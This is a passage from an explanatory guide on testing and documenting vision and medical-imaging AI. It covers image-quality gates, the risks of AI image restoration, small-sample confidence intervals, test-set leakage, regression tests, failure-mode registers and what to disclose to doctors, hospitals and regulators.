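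A late alert can be nearly as bad as no alert. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to look up and react. A test that only records whether the alert came on would count a warning half a second before impact as a success. Developers should measure how long the alert takes to appear after visibility drops, and how much time the driver has left to react.

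According to Carscoops, Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, after a fatal crash in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. An earlier alert might not have prevented those three crashes, and the update probably would not have affected the other six. Replaying old incidents through a new version of a gate is still a good test, and any team that keeps its recordings can do it. But the incidents that prompted the new version can't serve as independent evidence that it works.

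Nine incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often FSD encountered glare or fog and warned the driver correctly. The count may also be too low, since Electrek reports that the agency thinks Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. A gate that misses glare makes such crashes harder to find, because the car may keep no record that its cameras were impaired.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more records in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, says that the letter contains 24 requests due August 12 and that Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 a day for not responding. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that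 description is accurate, it matters for testing, because a gate that detects glare perfectly achieves little if the driver doesn't notice the alert. The investigation was still open when NHTSA sent the letter, and opening an engineering analysis does not mean that the agency has found a defect.

### Repairing the image first

Some damage is reversible. If a camera records every brightness value at half its true level, software can double the values and recover the picture almost exactly. But if the scene is too bright and the camera records every value above 255 as 255, two areas with true values of 270 and 320 become identical. Software can fill them with something plausible, but it has to draw on other pictures to do so, because this one no longer contains the difference.

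Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, apply this argument to AI that reconstructs or enhances medical scans. They work at the FDA, but the paper gives their own views, not the agency's policy. They accept that such software has benefits, including faster MRI scans and lower radiation doses in CT. But they object that it can make an image sharper and smoother but cannot add information about the individual patient. It can also add false details, and they cite a case in which it made the cartilage in a 30-year-old man's hip look damaged.

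Their clearest example is a brain MRI to which they added an artificial lesion. They reconstructed the scan from reduced measurements, once by a conventional method and once with a neural network. At fourfold acceleration, both images showed the lesion. At eightfold acceleration, which uses about an eighth of the usual measurements, neither did. The conventional image looked so bad that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the network's image looked good enough to use. The network's eightfold image even had a lower root mean squared error, which measures the average difference from the original pixels, than the conventional fourfold image that still showed the lesion.

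Delfino and colleagues also describe a study of liver CT scans by Jensen and colleagues. Three readers gave low-dose scans with AI reconstruction a slightly higher average quality score than standard-dose scans without it (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). Yet they found only 136 of 161 metastases (84.5%) on the low-dose AI scans, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the standard ones. The study changed both the dose and the reconstruction, so it can't show which of them caused the readers to miss more metastases. The AI scans also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, so neither that ratio nor readers' impressions of quality can be relied on to reveal that lesions are being missed.

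The readers in that study were people, but the problem is at least as serious for an automatic system. If restoration comes before the quality gate, the gate will probably accept the image because software has already sharpened it. The gate should therefore check the original.

A team should judge restoration by its effect on detection. It can run the detector on the same degraded images before and after restoration, and count the lesions found, missed and falsely reported. It should also try a version of the detector trained on degraded images, which may improve detection as much without the risk of invented detail. For small lesions, the team can test restoration more directly by adding a lesion to a copy of a healthy scan, then degrading and restoring both scans in the same way. If the results are practically identical, the lesion has been lost and no detector can recover it, however good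 the restored images look.

The melanoma clinic could reasonably use all three approaches. The family doctor's phone could check each photograph for blur and prompt the doctor to retake it while the patient is still in the room. Software could correct the colour balance, as long as no colour channel has reached its maximum. The model should cope with the level of noise that the clinic finds in most photographs. If the second photograph is also unreadable, it should go to a dermatologist without a score, because a low score on an unreadable image could easily give false reassurance.

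## What small sets of hard cases can show, and how to keep them apart from formal validation

To decide which kinds of image to refuse, a team needs to know how often its model fails on them, but it often has only a few examples to test. In the hip-fracture audit, the model was wrong on three of the six hips with abnormal bones. Some practitioners would call that noise, and others would restrict the model's use because of it. Practitioners also disagree about whether a team that keeps testing on hard cases gradually fits the model to the test and so spoils the formal validation.

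### What three errors in six cases can show

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated test sets, it would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version for an error rate p, measured on n cases, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model makes no errors, p is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though six correct answers proved that the model never fails. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

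centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For three errors in six cases, the centre is 0.50 and the half-width is 0.31, so the interval runs from about 19% to 81%. For no errors in six cases, it runs from 0% to 39%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such methods on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 results each. Even with 100 results, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval performed well at all sizes. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson for as few as three trials. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses it for yes/no results. All three are about testing other kinds of AI, but the calculation only requires that each answer is right or wrong.

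The lower end of the interval for the abnormal hips, 19%, is far above the model's overall error rate of 2.5%. However, the formula assumes that the choice of the six hips didn't depend on the results, and the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors. A fair estimate requires new cases, because she had reviewed every error in the set, and leaving out the three errors would leave only hips the model got right.

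A few hard cases are good evidence that a failure is possible and worth investigating, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. They are even weaker evidence that a model can handle a condition. A model that fails on a third of abnormal hips would still be correct on six in a row about 9% of the time.

### How many cases a pass requires

Suppose a team wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate under some condition is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no errors in n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59 (4.8%). The team therefore needs 59 cases with no errors. Dividing 3 by the rate gives an approximate number of cases, which is 60 here and 300 for a claim of under 1%.

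A test that allows no errors will also fail many good models. A model with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. Allowing a few errors makes the test fairer but requires more cases:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to claim under 5% | Chance that a model with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
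| 4 | 181 | 70% |

These calculations apply to proportions, such as sensitivity or an error rate. Dice scores and AUC need other methods, often the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test cases. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied intervals for 24 medical imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval can require a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and how researchers average it.

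According to André and colleagues, the FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval. Researchers often leave them out. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that over half of the 2023 papers at MICCAI, a major medical imaging conference, gave no measure of uncertainty.

### Comparing clean and degraded copies

Suppose a team tests 300 X-rays that show a fracture, once clean and once degraded:

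| | Found when degraded | Missed when degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Found when clean | 246 | 24 |
| Missed when clean | 6 | 24 |

Sensitivity is 90% on the clean copies (270 of 300) and 84% on the degraded ones (252 of 300), a loss of 6 points. Only the 30 fractures with different results contribute to the loss, which is (24 − 6) / 300. Its standard error is

√(((24 + 6)/300 − 0.06²) / 300) = 0.018

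The 95% interval is therefore 6 ± 3.5 points, or about 2.5 to 9.5. If the team had used 300 clean X-rays and 300 degraded ones from different patients, the same sensitivities would have given an interval of about 0.6 to 11.4 points.

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could easily produce a loss like this. If degradation made no difference, each of the 30 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would then be about 0.0014, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test does not measure the size of the loss, so the team should also report the interval. When only a few results change, the team should use the exact coin-toss calculation, because Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual approximations are unreliable in small samples.

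### Related images and repeated comparisons

All these formulas assume that each case is independent of the others. Frames from one video are not, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. Two X-rays of the same patient have the same problem. If each video supplies m frames, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same video, the number of independent cases is roughly

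number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If frames from the same video have a correlation of 0.5, 300 frames from 30 videos carry about as much information as 55 independent frames (300 / 5.5). Statisticians can widen the standard error to allow for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction still gave unreliable intervals when the data set was small. With few patients, it is safer to use one image from each, or to count each patient as one case and record an error if the model fails on any of that patient's images.

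A team that tests many conditions will also find some apparent failures by chance. Suppose it measures 20 slices of 30 cases each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in all of them. There is a 78% chance that at least one slice will have a measured error rate of 20% or more.

The simplest protection is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The blur result above (probability 0.0014) would pass with 20 comparisons, where the threshold is 0.0025, but not with 50, where it is 0.001. This correction is strict and can hide real failures, so a team still searching for failure modes could skip it and retest the worst slices on new cases instead.

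### From a test set full of hard cases to a field error rate

Developers often put a higher proportion of hard or positive cases into a test set than occurs in use, because otherwise there would be too few to measure. The overall error rate on such an *enriched* set does not apply to real use. To estimate the error rate in use, the team has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of real cases.

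The 400 hips in the hip-fracture audit are an example. Half of them had a fracture, compared with 14% of the emergency cases they came from. The model missed 4.5% of the fractures and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the other hips. The expected error rate in the emergency department is therefore

0.14 × 4.5% + 0.86 × 0.5% = 1.1%

and not the 2.5% measured on the enriched set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report the model's results at the clinical share of 14%. Sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 99.1%, which gives an error rate of about 1.5%. The reweighted figure was too low mainly because its false-alarm rate came from a single false alarm among 200 hips. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases, but the result is only as precise as the rates that go into it.

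The same calculation works for image quality. If half the X-rays in a test set are blurred, and the model is wrong on 15% of the blurred ones and 2% of the sharp ones, its error rate on the set is 8.5%. If only 5% of the hospital's X-rays are blurred, its error rate there is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 15% ≈ 2.7%.

This works only if the blurred X-rays in the set are typical of the hospital's blurred X-rays. If the team collected them because an earlier version of the model misread them, no weight can correct the result. Teams should choose hard cases by a written definition of the condition, such as blur, and keep cases found through errors in a separate group.

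### A test plan for one system

Here is a plan, with invented numbers, for deciding whether a hip-fracture detector at a single hospital is ready for formal validation.

*Intended use.* The detector flags possible hip fractures on frontal pelvic X-rays of adults in the emergency department. A doctor also reads every X-ray. The detector is not intended for children or for hips with implants.

The team sets the operating point, or threshold score, on tuning data and does not change it during the test. AUC alone isn't enough, since in the hip-fracture audit it stayed high at Stanford even though sensitivity fell sharply.

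*Conditions and limits.* Each patient contributes one image, and the two blur levels come from measurements of the hospital's own X-rays.

| Test | Cases | Acceptance limit | If the model misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-rays with a fracture | 300 | Finds at least 281 | Retrain, or choose a new threshold on tuning data |
| Ordinary X-rays without a fracture | 600 | Passes at least 555 as healthy | As above |
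| The same 300 fractures with blur that 5% of X-rays exceed | 300 pairs | Upper end of the interval for the loss is at most 5 points | Train on other blurred X-rays |
| The same 300 fractures with blur that 1% of X-rays exceed | 300 pairs | Upper end is at most 10 points | Refuse X-rays this blurred, and report the lost coverage |
| Fractures on X-rays degraded in real use | 50 | Misses at most 5 | A doctor reads such X-rays without the model's score |
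| Hips with abnormal bones or joints | 30 | Wrong on at most 2 | Exclude them from the intended use |
| Images outside the intended use | 59 | The quality gate refuses all of them | Repair the gate |

The limits on ordinary X-rays keep the lower end of the Wilson interval at 90% or more. If a model misses at most 5 of 50 fractures, we can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is under 20%. The limit of 2 errors in 30 abnormal hips supports the same bound. These claims are loose, but stricter ones would need more cases than a single hospital could easily find. If blur caused the loss in the earlier example (6 points, with an upper end of 9.5), the model would fail at the milder level of blur and pass at the more severe one.

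The team also reports sensitivity for each slice of the data, by age, sex, X-ray machine and type of fracture, with the number of cases and an interval for each. It gives the lowest figure next to the average. If any slice falls below 85%, the team collects new cases of that kind before deciding what to do, because the lowest of a dozen figures is low partly by chance.

The team should write down the limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who learns that the model missed 7 of 50 fractures can easily decide that 7 is acceptable. The limits are a judgement about harm, so doctors should help set them.

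This plan doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons, because the model has to pass every test. Adding tests makes a good model more likely to fail one, but it doesn't help a bad model pass. Repeated attempts, however, do increase the chance that a bad model passes. A model that truly misses 20% of fractures on degraded X-rays has about a 5% chance of passing that test. If the team tries three such versions, the chance that at least one passes can rise to 14%.

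### Does early testing spoil the later validation?

The main worry about early testing is repeated attempts. If a team tries 20 versions of a model on the same 100 images, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%, the best one will score about 95% if their errors are independent. The extra five points are due to luck and would not carry over to new images. With 10,000 images, the best version would score only about 90.6%.

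Textbooks therefore advise against tuning a model on its test set. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), once information from a test set has reached the modeller, that set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting depends on how developers use the set as well as how often. If they choose each change in response to the last result, they can in principle overfit substantially after relatively few tests.

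Studies of well-known benchmarks have found much less damage than this. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on newly collected images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which hundreds of teams had used for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that had scored higher on the old set generally scored higher on the new one too. If the gains had come only from reusing the old test images, the newest models should have lost their lead. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation. Models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so testing 20 of them gives a team far fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score.

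Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly. They trained 36,000 models with different *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. In each run, they picked the best of 30 models twice, once by its score on a tuning set and once by its score on the test set. The difference between the two models' test scores is the gain from tuning on the test set. These are the results for three of their five tasks:

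| Task | Average gain, by type of model | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |

The average gain was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best model stayed the same on every task. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is much smaller than worst-case theory predicts, and that researchers should report such tuning openly.

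This is good evidence about comparing models on large benchmarks, but it is much less reassuring for a team with a few dozen hard cases. Chance affects results more in small sets, and the gains were larger on MRPC, which has a pool of 4,076 examples, than on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000. There is also evidence that having many classes protects against overfitting, but a fracture detector has only two.

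Fregonara and colleagues also picked their settings at random, and they acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gains. A team that studies each error and then changes the model is using such a method. Formal validation needs accurate scores as well as the right ranking. If a model must reach 90% sensitivity, a one-point gain from luck can turn a fail into a pass.

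A team can test on hard cases as often as it likes without affecting the formal validation, provided that the validation uses different data. *Leakage* occurs when information from the validation data influences the model, and it undermines the validation.

### Preventing leakage

The team should set the validation data aside before development begins and keep its hard cases in a separate *stress set*. The team can use the stress set freely but should not present the scores as validation results. The validation data can also contain hard cases, as long as the team selects them by a definition and not because the model got them wrong.

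The team should then divide the data by patient. The development data for the audited hip-fracture model contained about 2.5 images per patient, partly because one pelvic X-ray can supply an image of each hip. Suppose a patient has three images and the team randomly assigns 10% of all images to the test set. If one of that patient's images lands in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others is in the development data. The model could then do well by recognising the patient's anatomy or the machine's settings. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues avoided this by assigning all of a patient's images to the same set. For the same reason, the team should keep degraded copies in the same set as their originals, repeat X-rays with the rejected ones, and frames with others from the same video.

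Splitting the data by patient doesn't show whether the model works at other hospitals, so the team should also keep all the data from at least one hospital out of development. Otherwise, the model can benefit from local habits that affect both the development and validation images, such as where radiographers place the side marker.

The team should log every run on the stress set, with the date, the versions of the model and data, the results, and any change it made afterwards. A reader who sees 40 runs in the log will know to trust the final score less than if there were two. The log should include failed and abandoned runs, because recording only the best attempts hides the selection that inflates the score.

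Before formal validation, the team freezes everything that affects the output, including the cropping software, the quality gate and the operating point. If the model fails validation and the team changes it, the next validation needs fresh data. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets for this situation, so that the team can use the old one for tuning. The team needs to reserve cases of rare conditions early, because there may be no time to collect more.

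Someone outside the development team can also hold the validation data and report only whether the model met each limit, which gives developers much less to tune on than a list of errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* mentions more formal versions of this idea, which add random noise to reported results and so allow many more tests before overfitting becomes a danger. On a set of 50 cases, though, noise strong enough to protect the data could easily obscure the result, so strictly limiting the number of runs seems more practical.

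### Turning solved failures into regression tests

After fixing a failure, a team should keep the cases that exposed it and test every new version on them. This *regression test* checks whether the old fault has come back. Retraining changes the whole model, so a new version might correct 15 errors but miss 9 fractures that the old version found. Accuracy would rise, but those 9 patients would go home without treatment. The regression set should therefore also include important cases that the model has always got right.

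If the team added the failed images to the training data, the model may pass a regression test because it has memorised them, so a pass is not evidence of how it performs on new cases of the same kind. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues trained models on their test data, and every model reached 100% accuracy on both image tasks. It is better to retrain on different images that show the same condition and to keep the original failures out of training.

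Even then, the score will probably be too high, because the team chose cases the model had got wrong. Suppose a model misses 30 of 300 fractures, and 10 of the 30 are so close to the threshold that retraining could change the result. The same model, retrained from a different random starting point, might find 5 of those 10 but miss about 5 borderline fractures it used to find. It would be no better overall, but it would seem to have improved if the team tested it only on the 30 old failures.

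The team should therefore report two results after a fix. The regression test shows whether the old failures have stayed fixed. To find out whether the model now handles the condition, the team also has to test it on new cases that meet the same written definition. For the abnormal hips in the plan, that means another 30 patients whose X-rays played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

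## What a record of a failure mode should contain

A failure-mode register has one entry for each failure mode. The entry keeps together what the team already has by the time it has fixed the failure: a written definition of the condition, regression test cases and a log of test runs. If these are in different places, it can be hard to work out six months later which run belongs to which failure.

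Engineers in other fields keep similar records, called hazard logs. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a project team starts its log once it begins identifying hazards, reviews it regularly and keeps it for the system's whole life.

### How practitioners handle failures

Developers of vision models often work with much less. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for about an hour each. All had worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years, though four had built a vision model only a few times.

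Each participant received the same fictional task. An intern had trained a model on pictures from the web to tell blind people what kind of room they were in, and had then left the company. The participants saw the model's accuracy, some example outputs and a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the model mistook each kind of room for each of the others. They had to decide whether the model was ready for use.

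Balayn and colleagues had planted several faults. For example, the web pictures showed fancy rooms in high resolution, whereas users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. Televisions appeared in all the living rooms and nowhere else, so the model could learn to recognize televisions instead of living rooms.

Most participants looked first at the confusion matrix and the most frequent mistakes. Only two, both experienced, worried about natural changes, such as darker images. Three quarters of those with medium or high experience discussed looking for less obvious failures only after the interviewer raised the subject.

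Participants tried to explain the mistakes by searching the images and heat maps for recurring objects. One suggested that the model might associate sinks with living rooms. Only three tested their explanations, for instance by masking part of a picture to see whether the score changed. The others usually went straight to a fix, such as adding images or changing the training settings, and checked whether the retrained model did better. This can work, but a better score after retraining does not prove that the explanation was right.

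No participant had a precise way to judge how severe a failure was. Participants made little use of documentation beyond tracking model versions. Yet they wanted to know how the intern had processed the images, which the intern could have recorded in a few sentences. Balayn and colleagues recommend recording intermediate models, the experiments on them and the reasons for each experiment.

The participants were describing what they would do with a fictional model and might be more thorough with their own. Some developers also have better tools. According to *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), three practitioners in a more recent study used tracking software that saves the settings and results of every experiment. A tracker can supply much of the evidence for a register, but somebody still has to write down what the failed cases have in common and who accepted the risk.

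### One complete entry

Here is an invented entry for a hip-fracture detector. Some patients arrive in the emergency department on a plastic transfer board. If the board is still under them during the X-ray, its edge can appear as a pale line across the hip.

| Field | Invented entry | Why the team records it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The edge of a transfer board crosses the neck of the thigh bone | Other people can find matching X-rays without seeing the model's output |
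| Observed behaviour | The score drops below the operating point, and the model misses the fracture | Misses and false alarms need different remedies |
| Example cases | Four missed fractures and two that the model found | Successes help to show where the condition ends |
| Counts and interval | Version 1.3 missed 12 of 40 fractures with a board edge (30%, interval 18–45%) and 4 of 80 similar fractures without one (5%, interval 2–12%) | A percentage alone hides the number of cases |
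| Model and data version | Model 1.3, cropping software 2.1, test set B2, threshold 0.40 | A change to any of these can change the result |
| Likely cause | Few training X-rays showed a board. Drawing a similar line on 60 fractures that the model had found made it miss 9 | Readers can tell a tested explanation from a guess |
| Severity | 4 out of 4: a patient may go home with a broken hip | The team can decide what to fix first |
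| Could a user notice? | Often not, because the score looks normal | A failure that users cannot notice needs another safeguard |
| Mitigation | Version 1.4 trained on 300 extra X-rays with boards. Radiographers remove the board when it is safe to do so | Anyone who changes the training data or the routine can see what depends on it |
| Remaining risk | Version 1.4 missed 4 of 50 new fractures with a board edge (8%, interval 3–19%) | The person who accepts the risk needs to know its size |
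| Owner | The lead developer. The senior radiologist decides whether to accept the risk | Somebody has to take the next step |
| Status | Accepted for version 1.4 only | Readers can see whether any work remains |
| Test that reproduces the failure | Run the 50 new fractures through the complete system. More than 5 misses reopens the entry | Anyone can check a later version |

The version field needs to cover data, settings and software libraries as well as the model. In *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied 100 issue reports from four open-source projects, including the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and scikit-learn. Of the 64 issues that concerned AI components, 28 required changes outside the production code, for example to data, settings or libraries. The sample is small and mostly not about vision models, but a hip-fracture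 detector also depends on all three.

A record should be allowed to list the cause of a failure as "unknown". *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that runs language models, includes only failures that occur under identifiable conditions, have a verifiable source and have a fully understood cause. The first two rules would suit a register of vision failures, but the third would exclude too many, because developers often cannot establish why a neural network made a mistake. They can still protect patients from a failure they do not understand.

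The field for whether a user could notice the failure is easy to overlook. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users may have noticed and said nothing, and the figure for vision models could be quite different. But a team can't assume that complaints will reveal most failures, especially if its model returns only a score.

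### From suspicion to acceptance and back

The invented entry began when a radiologist reviewed 11 missed fractures and noticed a board edge on three of them. She wrote down the condition, the three examples and the model version, and marked the entry *suspected*. User reports can also start an entry. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) illustrates this with an eyeglasses detector. Its developer looks for patterns in users' reports, retrains the model and keeps collecting reports to see whether the fault persists.

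A colleague who had not seen the detector's output then searched the archive and found 40 unused fractures that met the radiologist's definition. Version 1.3 missed 12 of them, and the team changed the status to *confirmed*. If it had missed only two, about the rate it misses without a board, the team would have closed the entry as *not confirmed* and kept it so that the next person to suspect the boards could see that somebody had already checked. MOD has the same rule for hazards, which teams close and mark but never delete.

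After adding the 300 training X-rays, the team marked the entry *mitigated*, meaning only that it had tried a fix. It trained the new version three times from different random starting points, having decided beforehand to keep the first. The three copies missed 4, 3 and 5 of the 50 new fractures. If they had missed 4, 14 and 11, the first result would probably have been luck. In one TensorFlow issue that Adnan and colleagues examined, repeated runs gave such inconsistent results that developers struggled to tell whether a patch had improved accuracy.

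The team marked the entry *retested* but did not close it, because the true miss rate could still have been as high as 19%. Because a doctor also reads every X-ray, the senior radiologist *accepted* the remaining risk, but only for version 1.4. Draft FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, similarly asked manufacturers to justify leaving known software faults unresolved by providing a risk assessment for the version they planned to release. The team would *close* the entry only if the condition could no longer occur, for instance because the hospital had bought boards that do not show up on X-rays.

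Six months later, the team retrained the detector for a new X-ray machine. Version 1.5 was slightly better overall, but it missed 13 of the 50 fractures, including 10 that version 1.4 had found. It found only one that version 1.4 had missed. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time, and 13 misses exceeded the limit of 5, so the team *reopened* the entry. The mitigation field listed the 300 extra X-rays, so a developer checked those first and found that someone had left them out when rebuilding the training set. With the X-rays restored, the next version missed 5, and the radiologist accepted the risk again.

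### Known failures, untested conditions and uses outside the scope

A register should also list important conditions that the team has never tested, as well as those outside the intended use. Each needs its own label:

| Condition | Label | Evidence | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board edge across the hip | Known failure | 4 misses in 50 | Warns doctors and retests each version |
| X-rays from a portable machine | Never tested | 0 cases | Collects cases, and has a doctor read these X-rays without the score until then |
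| X-rays of children | Outside the intended use | None needed for the present use | Refuses the X-ray |

If the team listed known failures, untested conditions and unintended uses together under "limitations", a doctor might conclude that the detector fails on portable X-rays, when it could work well on them, or that it is only slightly less accurate for children, when it wasn't designed for them. Leaving out untested conditions would be just as misleading, because readers could take a missing entry as a pass. The register should also give the number of cases tested, because "no known failures" can mean that the detector made no errors in 59 cases or that no cases were tested.

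The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025), a reporting template for models that analyse measurements over time, has a single section for limitations. Its examples include situations where developers expect the model to do badly, simulated edge cases that have not yet occurred in practice, and incomplete coverage of the operating conditions. All of these belong in a register, but the evidence column should show which failures have appeared only in simulation. The team's next step for those failures is to look for real cases, whereas an untested condition needs a first test of some kind.

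A condition's label can change, as when test results arrive for a portable machine that was labeled "never tested". If the hospital later wants to use the detector for children, the team should relabel that condition "never tested" and start collecting cases, because refusing children's X-rays has given the team no evidence of how the detector performs on them.

### Cost, false completeness and unread records

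Thirteen fields are a lot to fill in for every suspicion, and people who find a form tedious may stop reporting failures. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. More detail helps the recipient act faster, but a shorter form makes people more likely to submit a report. Its own form has six required fields and shows some of the others only when earlier answers make them relevant. The form produces reports in a standard format that software can read, so one report can go to several organisations.

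For a suspected failure, a development team needs to record only a condition, an example, a version and an owner. It can fill in the rest if it confirms the failure. Suppose a short entry takes ten minutes and completing one takes another three hours. If the team has 30 suspicions and confirms eight, the register takes 29 hours, compared with 95 if the team completed every entry. Most of the time spent on a confirmed entry goes to finding and testing cases, which the team would have to do anyway to know whether its fix worked.

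False completeness is harder to deal with. A register with 40 careful entries looks thorough, and readers may assume that it contains everything that can go wrong. A team can partly answer this by estimating how likely the next case is to reveal a failure mode that is not in the register. The classic method is the *Good–Turing estimate*:

Chance of a new failure mode ≈ failure modes seen exactly once / cases tested

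If a team tests 2,000 consecutive X-rays and finds 12 failure modes, six of them only once, the estimated chance that the next X-ray shows a new failure mode is 6 / 2,000 = 0.3%. A hospital that takes 50 X-rays a day could expect to see a new one after about a week, so the register is far from complete.

This estimate assumes the team fixed the sample size in advance. If the team keeps checking the estimate and stops testing when it looks low, the result will tend to be too optimistic. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. On records of real coding agents (AI systems that write software), their limit was tighter than those from two simple Good–Turing methods. They did not test it on vision models, but the mathematics only requires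 that someone can recognise a failure and decide whether it is new.

How a team groups failures affects the result. If it merges "board edge", "blanket fold" and "monitor cable" into "objects over the hip", fewer failure modes will have appeared only once, and the register will look more complete. One definition Li and colleagues suggest counts a failure as new if the existing mitigations would not fix it, which is also a sensible rule for opening an entry. The basic method also needs independent cases drawn at random from normal use, so a team can't apply it directly to a stress set. Even if the probability of a new failure mode is low, the risk may still be high, because the one failure mode still missing could be the most harmful.

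The third objection is that nobody will read the register. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe. He had led the official review, which criticised the written safety assessment by the manufacturer, BAE Systems. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the fire hazard, which had been recorded but not properly assessed.

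Shorter records would help, and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists "succinct" and "accessible" among the qualities proposed after the accident. But a short entry can still sit untouched for years. Making progress depend on the register seems more effective. For example, the team could refuse to freeze a model for formal validation while any severe entry has no owner or is still only suspected.

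Software can also use entries that people have forgotten, but it has to be able to find them. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a store of 400 notes about pitfalls in building recommendation systems, only four of which were linked to a type of failure. An AI agent planning an experiment could find the others only by searching for similar text, which had worked poorly. If every entry in a vision team's register instead names its test set and limit in a fixed format, a program can run all the tests after each retraining and reopen any entry that fails.

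## What developers must or should disclose

A development team writes its failure-mode register for its own use. A doctor deciding whether to trust a low score on one X-ray has no time to read all 13 fields of it, while a regulator may want more than the register contains. The team therefore has to decide which parts to share with each reader, though in some cases the law specifies this.

### Who needs which part of the record

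| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as a doctor or radiographer | Whether to rely on this output | Conditions that a person can recognise, what goes wrong, and what to do about it |
| Buyer, such as a hospital | Whether the model suits its patients and machines | Error rates and coverage by subgroup and machine, unresolved failures, untested conditions |
| Regulator | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The full entries, the test reports, and the reasons for accepting each risk |
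| Researcher | Whether the results are right and apply elsewhere | Exact definitions, the number of excluded cases, the model version and, if possible, the images |

A hospital that takes many of its X-rays with a portable machine may care more about a "never tested" entry for that machine than about any known failure. In its draft guidance on AI devices, FDA also counts patients as users if they operate the device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it. Someone who checks a mole with a phone app would need the same warnings as a doctor, in simpler language.

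The FDA asks manufacturers to treat missing or unclear information as a risk. If doctors do not know that a detector does badly on one subtype of a disease, they may not notice when it fails.

### One failure mode in four documents

Four kinds of document commonly carry this information. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the *model card* in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people, instruments and surroundings. A *datasheet*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, documents a data set by answering a fixed list of questions, including what information is missing and what errors or noise the data contain. *Instructions for use* come with the product. The manufacturer keeps its full evidence in a *technical file* for regulators.

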